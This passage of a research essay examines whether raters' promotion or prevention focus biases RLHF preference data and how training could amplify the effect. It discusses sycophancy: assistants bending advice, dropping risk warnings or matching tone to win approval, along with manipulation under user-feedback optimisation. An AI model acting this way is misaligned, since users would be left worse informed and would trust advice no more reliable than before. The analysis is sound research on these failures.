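The researchers then simulated majority votes by five raters, counting a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with votes drawn from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the less steady half was filtered out, and for 11 prompts when the steadier half was filtered out. The paper reports that filtering changes the verdict for 18.6% of prompts, which is close to those two counts added together.

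The measure is questionable because prompts on one theme can range from mild to severe. A careful rater who separates them will have a wide spread of scores and may look inconsistent. Vigilant people may also rate more consistently and be stricter about harm. If so, a filter meant to remove noise would leave a larger share of raters like Karl and strengthen any effect of framing fit on the average rating. No one has measured whether consistent raters tend to be more prevention-focused.

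### Why unpredictable inconsistency does not rule out framing fit

Ghafouri and colleagues found that none of 14 rater characteristics significantly predicted the inconsistency ratio among 97 PluriHarms raters. The characteristics included age, politics, education and three broad psychological factors taken from the questionnaires. Such psychological factors might be expected to predict inconsistency if personality affects how people respond to wording. Results from PRISM were similar. The researchers concluded that developers could not screen out inconsistent raters by looking for a particular type of person.

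This result does not test framing fit, because the ratio measures how much a person's scores vary, not in which direction. Suppose Ines gives the eager savings answer 70 and the vigilant one 60, while Karl gives them 60 and 70. Both score the answers ten points apart, so their focus cannot predict the size of the difference, but it does predict the direction, which is what the hypothesis is about. Both might also give the same scores a month later, so a developer who repeated questions to catch careless raters would find nothing wrong with either of them.

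### Confident and hesitant wording

Much of the earlier research on wording concerned confidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated their assertiveness. The researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers.

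Assertiveness and quality ratings correlated at .68, far higher than the effects of regulatory fit. This does not show that a confident tone alone caused the high ratings. Good answers may sound more assertive, and the instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims.

A year later, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four preference datasets that helped train a public reward model. Raters slightly disfavoured expressions of uncertainty such as "I'm not sure", which appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. They showed no preference for expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure". Plain statements, with neither kind of expression, did best. At least one of the four datasets was synthetic, so some of these choices may not have come from people.

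More recent evidence makes the effect of confidence look smaller still. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants to talk to four models each. GPT-5.4 scored the models' replies on several traits, including whether they committed to a clear position or hedged. After accounting for length and the other traits, taking a clear position had no detectable effect on ratings. It slightly raised a model's odds of being ranked first, by 7% for each point on a ten-point scale.

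Specific, tailored content mattered much more. Each extra point of specificity went with a rating about 4.9 points higher out of 100, and each extra point of sycophancy with a rating about 2.3 points higher. An opening reply with 100 more characters had 1.57 times the odds of being a participant's favourite. Hosking and colleagues' correlation did not separate assertiveness from specificity, sycophancy or length, which may explain why it was so high. *PRISM-X* relied on small and fairly old Llama models, so its results may not hold for the more polished answers that people compare today.

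Confidence is also different from eagerness. "You will avoid getting there late" is as confident as "you will get there sooner". But in ordinary writing, vigilant answers probably contain more warnings and qualifications, so raters who dislike hedging could appear to prefer eager wording in general. An analyst studying framing in existing data would need to control for hedging.

### Reasoning, warmth and refusals

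Raters respond to content as well as tone. In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label features of paired summaries that people had already compared for OpenAI. For Reddit posts, the feature with the greatest advantage was having the same purpose as the original post, such as asking for advice. Across the different kinds of text, summaries that were too short, went off topic or invented facts consistently did badly.

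The most detailed study of language in PRISM is *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, by Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025). They used Google's Perspective software to estimate the probability that each reply showed qualities such as reasoning, compassion, curiosity or personal storytelling. Well-reasoned and nuanced replies did best. The model's coefficient implies that when the software's estimate for reasoning and nuance rose by ten percentage points, the odds of a reply getting the top score rose by about 11%. The paper gives 18% because it divides the effect of a rise from 0 to 100% by ten, as though the relationship were linear. Personal stories lowered a reply's chances, and compassion raised scores slightly.

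The results also depended on how researchers measured preference. Replies that showed curiosity were a little more likely to get the top score, but their average score was lower. A developer who keeps only the winner of each comparison could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who keeps the scores. Framing fit might also look different in the two kinds of data.

The way a response is phrased seems to affect ratings even when the user does not get an answer. *Let Them Down Easy!*, a 2025 study of how chatbots refuse requests, found that a direct refusal lowered helpfulness ratings by 3.25 points and a refusal with an explanation lowered them by 2.70. An explanation adds information as well as softening the tone, so this comparison, like most others in this field, does not isolate the effect of framing. None of these studies held the content constant and changed only the framing,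 as a frame-swapped pair would.

### Differences between raters

Framing fit also requires lasting differences between raters. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that raters' demographic and psychological characteristics explained 2.3% of the variation in harm scores, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of characteristics, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. People who had seen more toxic content online gave higher scores, while male, liberal and more educated raters gave lower ones.

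The 2.3% figure is equivalent to a correlation of .15, which is also a reasonable estimate of framing fit from persuasion research. An effect of the expected size would therefore always look small beside the differences between texts. Li and colleagues also tested whether some kinds of people react more strongly to particular content, which is closer to the hypothesis. For instance, raters who valued authority and power reacted more strongly to sexual content. These interactions were statistically clear but tiny, with coefficients of about 0.03.

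Kyrychenko and colleagues found a similar interaction for actual replies. Participants in PRISM's survey said whether an AI should reflect their values or cultural perspectives. Those who agreed scored replies that showed curiosity higher, and well-reasoned replies lower, than participants who thought this less important. The groups differed much less in how much they liked respect and compassion. This is the best evidence so far that a measured characteristic of raters changes how much they value a quality of the writing. However, the characteristic was an opinion about AI, and replies that ask questions differ in substance from those that set out arguments.

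There is less research on personality in the usual sense. Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Matters*, sorted 32 students into four personality types and had each complete four tasks with either GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. Students classed as "Rationals" rated GPT-4 at 4.3 out of 5 and Claude at 3.7, while "Idealists" rated GPT-4 at 3.6 and Claude at 4.4. Across all students, the two models had almost the same average rating, 3.87 and 3.85.

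The opposite preferences cancel out in the average, as preferences caused by framing fit could, but the study is weak evidence that these preferences are real. Only four students of each type used each model, and even the larger of the two differences would not be statistically significant in a simple comparison of two groups of four. The two models also differ in much more than wording. *PACIFIC* (2026) links a larger set of preferences to the "Big Five" personality traits, but the preferences are synthetic, so the links aren't evidence of how people with those traits would rate an answer.

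*PRISM-X* tests whether a person's past ratings help predict what they will like later. The researchers trained one model on everyone's 2023 ratings together and another on the same ratings with an adjustment for each individual. Two years later, participants rated the individually adjusted model only 1.46 points higher out of 100. People therefore seem to have some lasting personal tastes, but training on their shared tastes achieved most of the improvement. The method may also have had too little data, with about 45 ratings per person.

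Some apparently personal differences in preference could be noise. In the same study, participants rated and ranked the four models after each set of conversations. They ranked their highest-rated model first only 68.8% of the time, even though they made both judgments in the same sitting.

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) examined votes from the public comparison site Arena on creative and everyday questions that did not need technical accuracy. Voters chose a winner in 78.8% of comparisons, but the analysis found no single set of criteria behind their choices, which suggests that people can be decisive without agreeing on what they want. Framing fit could be one of many reasons they differ, along with mood, culture and ideas of what a good poem is.

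### What is missing without a measure of focus

Estimating $\varphi$ requires the rater's focus and frame-swapped pairs, and existing data has neither. Real answers to the same question rarely give the same advice in different words.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for discovering which features of responses raters reward, without choosing the features in advance. It found that a small number of features accounted for most of the preference signal in seven datasets. In one of these, Community Alignment, estimating how much weight each rater gave to subjective features improved predictions of people's choices.

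Suppose the method found a feature for eager wording, with a positive weight for Ines and a negative one for Karl. This would show that they react differently to eager wording, which is more than anyone has shown so far. But Karl's weight might be negative because he finds cheerful answers insincere, or because he learned at a previous job to distrust sales talk. To connect the difference to framing fit, we would need to know whether people with negative weights tend to have a prevention focus.

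Researchers could try to estimate focus from existing data. PRISM participants described their values and guiding principles in their own words, and some probably wrote about growth and ambition while others wrote about duty and security. The values questionnaire in PluriHarms covers both achievement and security. These would be rough substitutes, so if an analysis based on them found no effect, poor measurement might be the reason.

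### Recontacting raters

A better option is to go back to the raters and measure their focus. PRISM is the most promising dataset for this, because Kirk and colleagues have already recontacted 530 participants and obtained their consent to link the new answers to the old. That session took 52 minutes on average, and participants were paid £12 an hour. A questionnaire like the one in the exercise-advert experiment, which has 14 statements, would take a few minutes. Participants could then judge some frame-swapped pairs, which would supply the other missing part.

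If all 530 returned, a study would have about a 93% chance of detecting a correlation of .15 between focus and preference, but only a 69% chance if half did. Some might object to the questions, since psychological characteristics were among the least popular choices when *PRISM-X* asked what information an AI company could acceptably use to personalise a model. Those who refuse could differ in focus from those who answer, because cautious people may be more reluctant to share such information.

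In 2025, 92% of the returning participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. If chronic focus is as stable, measuring it now could help explain the old ratings despite the gap in time. A new measurement could not recover a person's situational focus on the day they gave those ratings.

Talking to an AI may temporarily change what people care about. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that conversations with language models moved people's priorities towards personal success by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the study's scale. The shift had largely disappeared when participants later answered the same questions without an AI. It seems closer to promotion than to prevention, although the study measured neither. Researchers who recontact raters should therefore measure focus both before and after the rating task, in case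 a long session of reading AI responses makes raters a little more promotion-focused.

Other datasets are less suitable. PluriHarms has only 100 raters, which would give a 32% chance of detecting a correlation of .15, and its raters judged requests instead of responses. HelpSteer2, a widely used preference dataset, originally included only scores averaged across several raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that it now includes the individual annotations. However, researchers would also need to know which annotations came from the same person and be able to contact that person.

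*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes a dataset that records what raters read while they compare two responses, with estimates for individual words. If the dataset also included a measure of focus, it could show whether Karl spends longer on phrases like "keep you from falling behind" before he chooses. That would help separate framing fit from a simple difference in taste, because one proposed explanation of regulatory fit is deeper processing, which would lead people to read fitting words more carefully.

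## How a small bias in ratings could grow in training

No existing dataset shows how strong framing fit is, but a simple model can show how an effect of a given strength would change an AI assistant. All the model's inputs are illustrative. The closest thing to a measurement is the estimate of 0.12 from the exercise adverts, which is not distinguishable from zero. If the true effect is zero, there is no bias for training to amplify.

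### Three cases

Suppose a rater gives each answer the score

$$\text{score} = q + b f s$$

where $q$ is now the answer's own quality, $f$ is the rater's focus as before (+1 for Ines, −1 for Karl), and $s$ is +1 for eager wording and −1 for vigilant wording. The strength of framing fit is $b$. Ines adds $b$ to the eager savings answer and subtracts $b$ from the vigilant one, so her two scores differ by $2b$, which is the $\varphi$ of the earlier formula. If $b$ is 0.1, the difference is 0.2, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives her a 55% chance of picking the eager answer. Karl has a 55% chance of picking the vigilant one. In this model $b$ is almost the same as the correlation between focus and choice, so 0.1 is slightly below the .15 that seems a safe estimate for messages written by people.

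In an evenly split pool, the opposite preferences cancel out, apart from a tiny remainder when one answer is better. If the eager answer is better by one point, the pooled choices imply a gap of 0.99 instead of 1.

If 70% of the raters resemble Ines, the eager answer wins 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 45%, or about 52% of comparisons. The reward gap that fits those choices is $\ln(0.52/0.48)$, about 0.08.

In the third case, the reward model receives the user's focus as an input, so it can learn the full gap of 0.2 in favour of eager wording for users like Ines and the same gap in favour of vigilant wording for users like Karl. The balance of the pool no longer matters, as long as it contains enough people of each kind. A developer might be able to get a rough idea of a user's focus from their past ratings or way of writing, without a questionnaire. If the guess were right three times in four, the learned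 gap would be about 0.1.

### How training enlarges a gap

A 52% to 48% vote looks harmless, but a language model trained on it does not have to write eagerly 52% of the time. For an ideal training run, the usual objective, with its penalty for drifting from the starting model, has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study a different bias. For an eager answer $E$ and a vigilant answer $V$ it gives

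$$\frac{\pi^*(E)}{\pi^*(V)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(E)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(V)} \times e^{\,\text{gap}/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\pi^*$ is the trained one, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty (written $\beta$ when the objective first appeared). The reasoning is that moving probability from the vigilant answer to the eager one earns the reward gap but costs more in penalty the further the model drifts. Training stops paying off when $\lambda$ times the change in log-odds equals the gap.

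Developers typically set the penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.05$ and a gap of 0.08, the exponent is 1.6, so training multiplies the odds of eager wording by about 5. A model that wrote each version half the time before training would write the eager one 83% of the time afterward.

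| Case | Raters choosing the favoured wording | Reward gap | Trained model, λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split pool | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% promotion-focused pool | 52% | 0.08 | 69% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| Reward model knows the user's focus | 55% | 0.20 | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The favoured wording is the eager one in the second row and the one that matches the user in the third. These figures are very sensitive to $b$. If we take the confidence interval from the exercise adverts as a range for $b$, the 83% could be anything from 38% to 99%.

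Slocum and colleagues prove an equivalent result in terms of votes: training raises the majority's share to the power $1/\lambda$. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and the penalty is 0.1, the trained model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. Their analysis extends to trivial choices of wording, such as between two synonyms. An exact tie would stay a tie, but a 51% to 49% split would become 98% to 2% at a penalty of 0.01.

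With $\lambda = 1$ the trained model would reproduce the raters' own proportions, including their mistakes. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement was probably random error. Favouring the majority filters out such errors, but it does not filter out framing fit in a skewed pool, because the majority's choices reflect it. Slocum and colleagues suggest controlling the variety of a model's output separately from its closeness to the starting model. They found that a middle setting worked best, because too much variety lowered quality.

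Shapira and colleagues also show that a bias has little room to grow when the starting model already strongly favours one option. If the starting model used eager wording in only 1% of its answers to a question, the skewed pool would raise that to about 5%. But the starting model's preference limits the bias less when the gap is larger, and the same 1% would become 36% for a user identified to the reward model as promotion-focused.

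An experiment supports the direction of this effect, though it did not test wording. Shapira and colleagues measured whether public reward models gave higher scores to answers that agreed with a user's mistake or to answers that corrected it. They then sampled several answers to each question from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common where the scores favoured it and less common where they favoured correction.

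The closest published parallel to the framing-fit model is about the strain of rating work. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suspect that raters who work under distressing conditions come to prefer emotionally validating answers. In their example, this raises the preference for such answers from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. With a penalty of 0.05, that gap would move a model from 50% to 92%. Their inputs are illustrative too, and nobody has measured the effect in a real system.

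### Focus as hidden context

A rater's focus is an example of hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. The paper gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. The assistant learns to leave the grant out, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the rest.

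Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a score from voting theory that here is a response's average probability of beating the alternatives. They also prove that this ranking agrees with the raters' average utility under certain conditions. One condition is that a rater's deviation from the average on one response is independent of their deviation on another. Framing fit violates this condition because a rater who scores eager wording 0.1 higher also scores vigilant wording 0.1 lower.

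Even so, framing fit differs from the Pell Grant problem, where counting votes gives the wrong result because it ignores how much the information is worth to poorer students. In the 70% promotion-focused pool, the average score is 0.08 higher for eager wording. A fairer way of combining the raters' choices would not remove this bias, because even a method that recovered their average scores perfectly would learn it.

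The gap also depends on how much chance affects raters' choices. In the main model, raters who lean towards one wording still pick the other 45% of the time, so the gap is only 0.08. If every rater followed even the slightest inclination, 70% of the skewed pool would pick the eager answer and the gap would be 0.85.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something hidden is affecting people's judgments. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

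Framing fit would be much harder to detect than a conflict between two sets of instructions. If answer quality varied with a standard deviation of one point, a shift of 0.1 points up or down would add only about 1% to the variance.

### Who the raters might be

Whether a pool of raters is skewed depends on who is in it. There are no measurements of raters themselves, so the closest evidence comes from studies of students and members of online survey panels.

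Two samples suggest that a majority could plausibly lean towards promotion. *Sense of Personal Control Intensifies Moral Judgments of Others’ Actions* surveyed 128 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork site. Men averaged 3.64 for promotion and 3.29 for prevention, and women averaged 3.38 and 2.96. In *Room for advancement*, a study of performance feedback, the averages were 3.73 for promotion and 3.31 for prevention. If promotion and prevention scores each follow a bell curve and are unrelated to each other, about 64% of the first sample and 67% of the second scored higher on promotion than on prevention.

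That is close to the 70% in the model, but the comparison is unreliable because the promotion and prevention scales use different questions. A higher score on one does not necessarily mean a stronger motive.

The balance between promotion and prevention also varies by country. Cheon, Nam and colleagues (2021), in *Cultural Variability in the Attribute Framing Effect*, compared American workers on Mechanical Turk with members of Korean survey panels. The Koreans leaned more towards prevention in both studies. A review by Kurman and Hui (2011), *Promotion, Prevention or Both*, describes a survey in which promotion exceeded prevention most in the United States and Italy, and least in Japan, India and China.

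Promotion scores do not always follow an East-West divide. *On “Feeling Right” in Cultural Contexts* (Fulmer, Gelfand and colleagues, 2010) reports scores for 1,107 students in nine countries. The United States had the highest average, 3.73, but France had the lowest, 3.16, below Japan and South Korea at 3.28. *The “I” in us, or the eye on us*, a study of regulatory focus in relationships, notes that Italians did not differ from Chinese participants in promotion.

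Only about 9% of the variation in the students' promotion scores was between countries, so nationality is a weak predictor of any one rater's focus, but it could still shift the balance of a large pool. In a country one standard deviation above the average country, about 62% of people would score above the international average instead of 50%. If 62% of a pool were promotion-focused, a penalty of 0.05 would raise the share of eager wording from 50% to about 72%.

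Hiring more raters does not guarantee balance if they come in clusters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200 are equivalent to only about 48 independent raters if members of the same group are slightly alike (a correlation of 0.1). That correlation is close to the 9% for countries. With 48 independent raters, the proportion who are promotion-focused would typically differ from the true figure by about seven percentage points by chance, compared with less than two points for 1,000.

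The model also simplifies focus by making every rater +1 or −1, although a person can be high or low on both kinds of focus. In Kurman and Hui's data, students in Hong Kong were high on both. A rater like that might like both savings answers equally, while a rater low on both might not care about the framing. Subtracting one score from the other gives both raters an $f$ near zero, so a pool with many of them would show a weaker effect than the model predicts.

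### Errors in the reward model

The 83% and 98% figures assume that the reward model learns the raters' preferences exactly. A developer would need about 5,000 comparisons of otherwise equal answers to have an 80% chance of telling a 52% preference from an even split. Detecting the full gap of 0.2 would take about 800 comparisons for each type of user. Large datasets contain far more comparisons, but few are between answers that differ only in framing.

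Reward models can also favor wordings that no group of raters prefers. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested the most downloaded reward model on Hugging Face at the time. It gave "Paris is the capital" a 71% chance of beating "The capital is Paris". Across 26 pairs of paraphrases, its predictions differed from people's estimated preferences by an average of 18 percentage points. The sample is small, the estimates came from three annotators who guessed how ten people would vote, and newer reward models may do better. But that error is far larger than the two-point shift in the skewed pool.

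Such errors would weaken framing fit, because they would favour eager wording on some questions and vigilant wording on others. Suppose the error in the gap varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.9, which is roughly what those 18 points imply. At a penalty of 0.05, the trained model would use one wording almost every time on most questions, but which one would depend mostly on the error. Over many questions, it would use eager wording about 54% of the time in the skewed pool and matched wording about 59% of the time under personalisation. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the figures would be 64% and 82%. Training with a more accurate reward model would therefore reproduce more of the framing fit in the raters' choices.

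Collecting more comparisons would not solve the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the improvement from training against a reward model grows very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The same pattern appeared with the idealised training formula. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates errors that more data can reduce from errors that come from the training objective and can remain even with unlimited data. Framing fit in a skewed pool would be an error of the second kind. The paper also notes that penalised training does not always make a model's answers less varied than people's, because the result depends on the rewards and the starting model.

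### Early stopping and the size of the penalty

Real training usually stops before it reaches the ideal solution. Stopping halfway, measured in log-odds, would have the same effect as doubling the penalty, and eager wording would reach 69% instead of 83% in the skewed pool. Developers often stop when further training makes answers worse, but that check would not detect framing fit, because the eager and vigilant answers give the same advice.

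Selecting from a few samples has a much weaker effect than the formula predicts. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question, half of them eager, and their quality varies with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring answer would have eager wording about 54% of the time with a gap of 0.08, and matched wording about 59% of the time with a gap of 0.2. Differences in quality would mostly determine which answer scored highest.

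The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the scores. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calculates that with a perfect reward model, a penalty of 0.1 turns a preference above 70% into one above 99%. But it notes that reward models often overfit their training data, and suggests that the penalty may then help calibrate their scores. For instance, if overfitting doubled every gap between scores, a penalty of 0.1 would have the same effect as a penalty of 0.05 on accurate scores.

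### Competing preferences

Training enlarges every difference in reward, so the result depends on raters' other preferences as well as framing fit. If all raters gave vigilant wording an extra 0.1 points, the gap in the skewed pool would change from 0.08 in favour of eager wording to 0.02 against it. At a penalty of 0.05, the trained model would then use eager wording 40% of the time instead of 83%. The effect of personalisation would be harder to cancel out. Ines would still get eager wording 88% of the time, and Karl would almost always get vigilant wording.

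Length alone could outweigh the effect. In *PRISM-X*, an extra 100 characters in an opening reply gave it the same advantage as a reward gap of about 0.45.

A preference for positive wording could also work against framing fit. Cheon and colleagues asked some people for the lowest number of positive reviews out of 100 they would need to buy a product, and others for the highest number of negative reviews they would tolerate. The first group needed 63 positive reviews on average, while the second group's answers implied a minimum of 78. The difference was larger among prevention-focused people. If they also respond more strongly to positive wording in AI answers, Karl might choose the eager answer for its cheerful tone despite his prevention focus. But the two groups did different tasks, and neither task involved judging a piece of writing.

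Training also amplifies real differences in quality. If the vigilant savings answer were half a point better, perhaps because it also explained how to choose an account, the 70% promotion-focused pool would still prefer it, and the trained model would write the vigilant version more than 99.9% of the time.

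## Whether framing fit would make models sycophantic

Training on ratings could teach an assistant to use eager wording, or to match its wording to each user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please people even when that makes its answers less true or less useful to them, so neither habit is automatically sycophantic. A model that describes good advice in terms Karl likes pleases him without making the advice worse. It becomes sycophantic if it starts to change the advice to please him as well.

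Researchers define sycophancy in several ways. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for a model that seeks human approval "in unwanted ways", without specifying which ways are unwanted. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction or qualification. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies social sycophancy, in which a model affirms users' actions, perspectives and self-image. Such a model can flatter users while contradicting them, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

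These definitions mostly concern what a model endorses. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) criticises earlier classifications for overlooking emotional alignment and treats personalisation as a dimension that applies across types of sycophancy.

### Tone, matched wording and bent content

The mildest result of framing fit would be the same shift in tone for everyone. Ines and Karl would both get the eager savings answer because most raters leaned towards promotion. This would be a bias in style, like a habit of writing long answers. It would hardly flatter Karl, since it would ignore his taste and he might find the answer less appealing.

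When the assistant matches its wording to each user, Ines gets the eager version of the savings answer and Karl gets the vigilant one. This pleases them both, which meets half of the definition of sycophancy, but it meets the other half only if the wording leaves them worse informed or more willing to accept poor advice.

Distorting the content of an answer to suit someone is sycophancy by any of these definitions. Suppose the assistant tells Ines to put her emergency savings into shares because she could "get there sooner", and doesn't mention that the shares might fall just when she loses her job. With Karl, it might list so many dangers that he keeps years of savings in cash at home. Karl's case is easier to miss because people tend to imagine sycophantic answers as cheerful, but a gloomy answer can also be what someone wants to hear.

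Preferences about tone could distort the content of answers even if no rater wants less information, because warnings tend to sound vigilant. Suppose a warning about risk makes an answer 0.15 points better, but its tone lowers the score by 0.2 points with people like Ines. If the reward model accounts for her focus, the warning lowers the score by 0.05 points overall. With a penalty of 0.05, training would reduce the share of answers to Ines that include the warning from 50% to 27%. For Karl, the warning would raise the score by 0.35 points and appear almost every time.

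A uniform tilt could also remove some warnings. In the pool where 70% of raters are promotion-focused, answers would lose 0.08 points for the vigilant tone, and the warning would appear in 80% of answers instead of 95%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a developer should not assume that changing the tone leaves the content unchanged.

Which of these changes can happen depends on what the model can find out about its rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model generally has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer. It can learn only what works on average, which could produce a uniform tilt but not matched wording. The main exception is a rater who writes their own messages to the model, because those messages contain clues about them. Users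 who click thumbs-up on answers to their own questions leave the same kind of clues, so their feedback carries more risk of matched wording and of content changed to suit the individual.

### "Framing" in sycophancy tests

Some sycophancy tests use the word "framing" for something else. ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy, includes a framing score that measures how often a response accepts the user's premise instead of challenging it (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Blame The Preferences*).

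Suppose Karl asks how to store £250 a month at home because he believes that a bank failure would wipe out his savings. His premise is wrong if deposit insurance covers the money. An assistant could accept or correct it in either kind of wording:

| Wording | Accepts the premise | Corrects the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | "A fireproof safe will keep you from losing your money." | "Deposit insurance keeps you from losing this money if the bank fails. Cash at home has no such protection." |
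| Eager | "A fireproof safe is a great way to start building your savings." | "Deposit insurance covers this money if the bank fails, so you can open an account and watch it grow." |

ELEPHANT's framing score measures whether an answer accepts the user's premise (the columns), while framing fit is about whether the answer suits the user's motivation (the rows). The best answer for Karl may be the vigilant correction, which suits his motivation but rejects his premise.

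Even within ELEPHANT, accepting a premise is separate from being supportive. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Both versions validated the user in 94% of responses, but the mild version accepted the user's premise in 59% and the strong one in 72%.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a sycophancy benchmark, cites evidence that models' measured sycophancy changes substantially when a user asks a question instead of making an assertion. If promotion-focused users make more assertions, a model might agree with them more often for that reason alone. A study comparing them with prevention-focused users would have to keep the form of the messages the same.

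### Whether matched wording is a flaw or a service

Good teachers and doctors adapt how they explain things, and there is a reasonable case for an assistant to do the same. Savings advice helps Karl only if he sets up the transfer. In persuasion experiments, matched messages have had small positive effects on people's intentions and behaviour. If vigilant wording gives Karl the same information as the eager version and makes him slightly more likely to start saving, he is better off. Using one style for everyone would not make the assistant neutral, because any style suits some people more than others.

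An experiment by Cheng and colleagues somewhat supports the view that tone distorts judgment less than content does. They asked 804 people to imagine being in a dispute in which other readers had judged them to be in the wrong. Each participant read an AI response that affirmed or criticised their behaviour, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Affirmation made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends, while style had no significant effect on either.

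However, the experiment tested warmth rather than fit. The researchers did not match the style to participants' motivation, so opposite effects on people like Ines and people like Karl could have cancelled out. The experiment shows that a friendly tone need not change people's moral judgments, but it does not test whether a fitting tone changes their view of advice.

The main objection to matched wording is that it could make people more willing to follow advice without making the advice more accurate. In the early laboratory studies, matched messages improved opinions of a proposal without adding a new reason to support it. Suppose an assistant's savings advice is sound 90% of the time, and users follow 50% of it in plain wording and 60% in matched wording. For every 1,000 pieces of advice, matching would lead them to follow 90 more sound ones and 10 more unsound ones. The share of followed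 advice that is sound would stay at 90%, so users would trust the assistant more even though it was no more reliable.

Whether matched wording does more good than harm depends on the stakes. It makes users worse off overall if following one unsound piece of advice does more harm than following nine sound ones does good. An unsuitable savings account may cost someone a little interest, while an unsuitable investment could wipe out their emergency fund. The example also assumes that fit makes all advice more attractive. If fit instead strengthens users' existing reactions to advice, only those who fail to recognise bad advice would be at greater risk.

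Another objection is that vigilant wording may influence Karl only while he is unaware of the matching, which would make it hard to defend as a service. He may follow the advice because he mistakes feeling right for evidence. In that case, explaining the matching to him might remove the effect, as it did in some of the laboratory experiments. If the wording instead helps him understand the advice, he should still benefit from it after the explanation.

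Users may not notice the influence on their own. In a preprint with the same title as the later article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people called a sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" about as often as a non-sycophantic one. A difference in framing is probably even harder to notice than a difference in whose side the model takes.

The objection is weaker if Karl chooses a cautious style himself, because he then knows that the style reflects his preference and not the quality of the advice. He gets no such warning if an assistant infers his focus from old conversations.

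Matched wording therefore seems acceptable when the advice is sound, the response states all the relevant risks, and the user understands them as well as they would from a plain answer. It becomes sycophantic when it wins approval by making weak advice seem stronger.

People view some of what researchers call sycophancy positively. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes a questionnaire with three facets. One of them, Excitement, was associated with positive perceptions of a model, but another, Obsequiousness, was not. The paper also reports a link between sycophancy and empathy. An eager answer about savings might score higher on Excitement than a vigilant answer that gives the same advice. If so, the scale would count a difference in tone as greater sycophancy.

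### Evidence that people reward agreement

Most evidence that human feedback encourages sycophancy is about agreement with the user. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 23 features in 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

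No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. A 56% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24, close to the 0.20 calculated earlier for a reward model with access to the user's focus. Training can therefore amplify a preference for agreement about as much as it would amplify framing fit of the assumed strength. Sharma and colleagues estimated their effect from real comparisons, but the strength of framing fit in ratings is still a guess.

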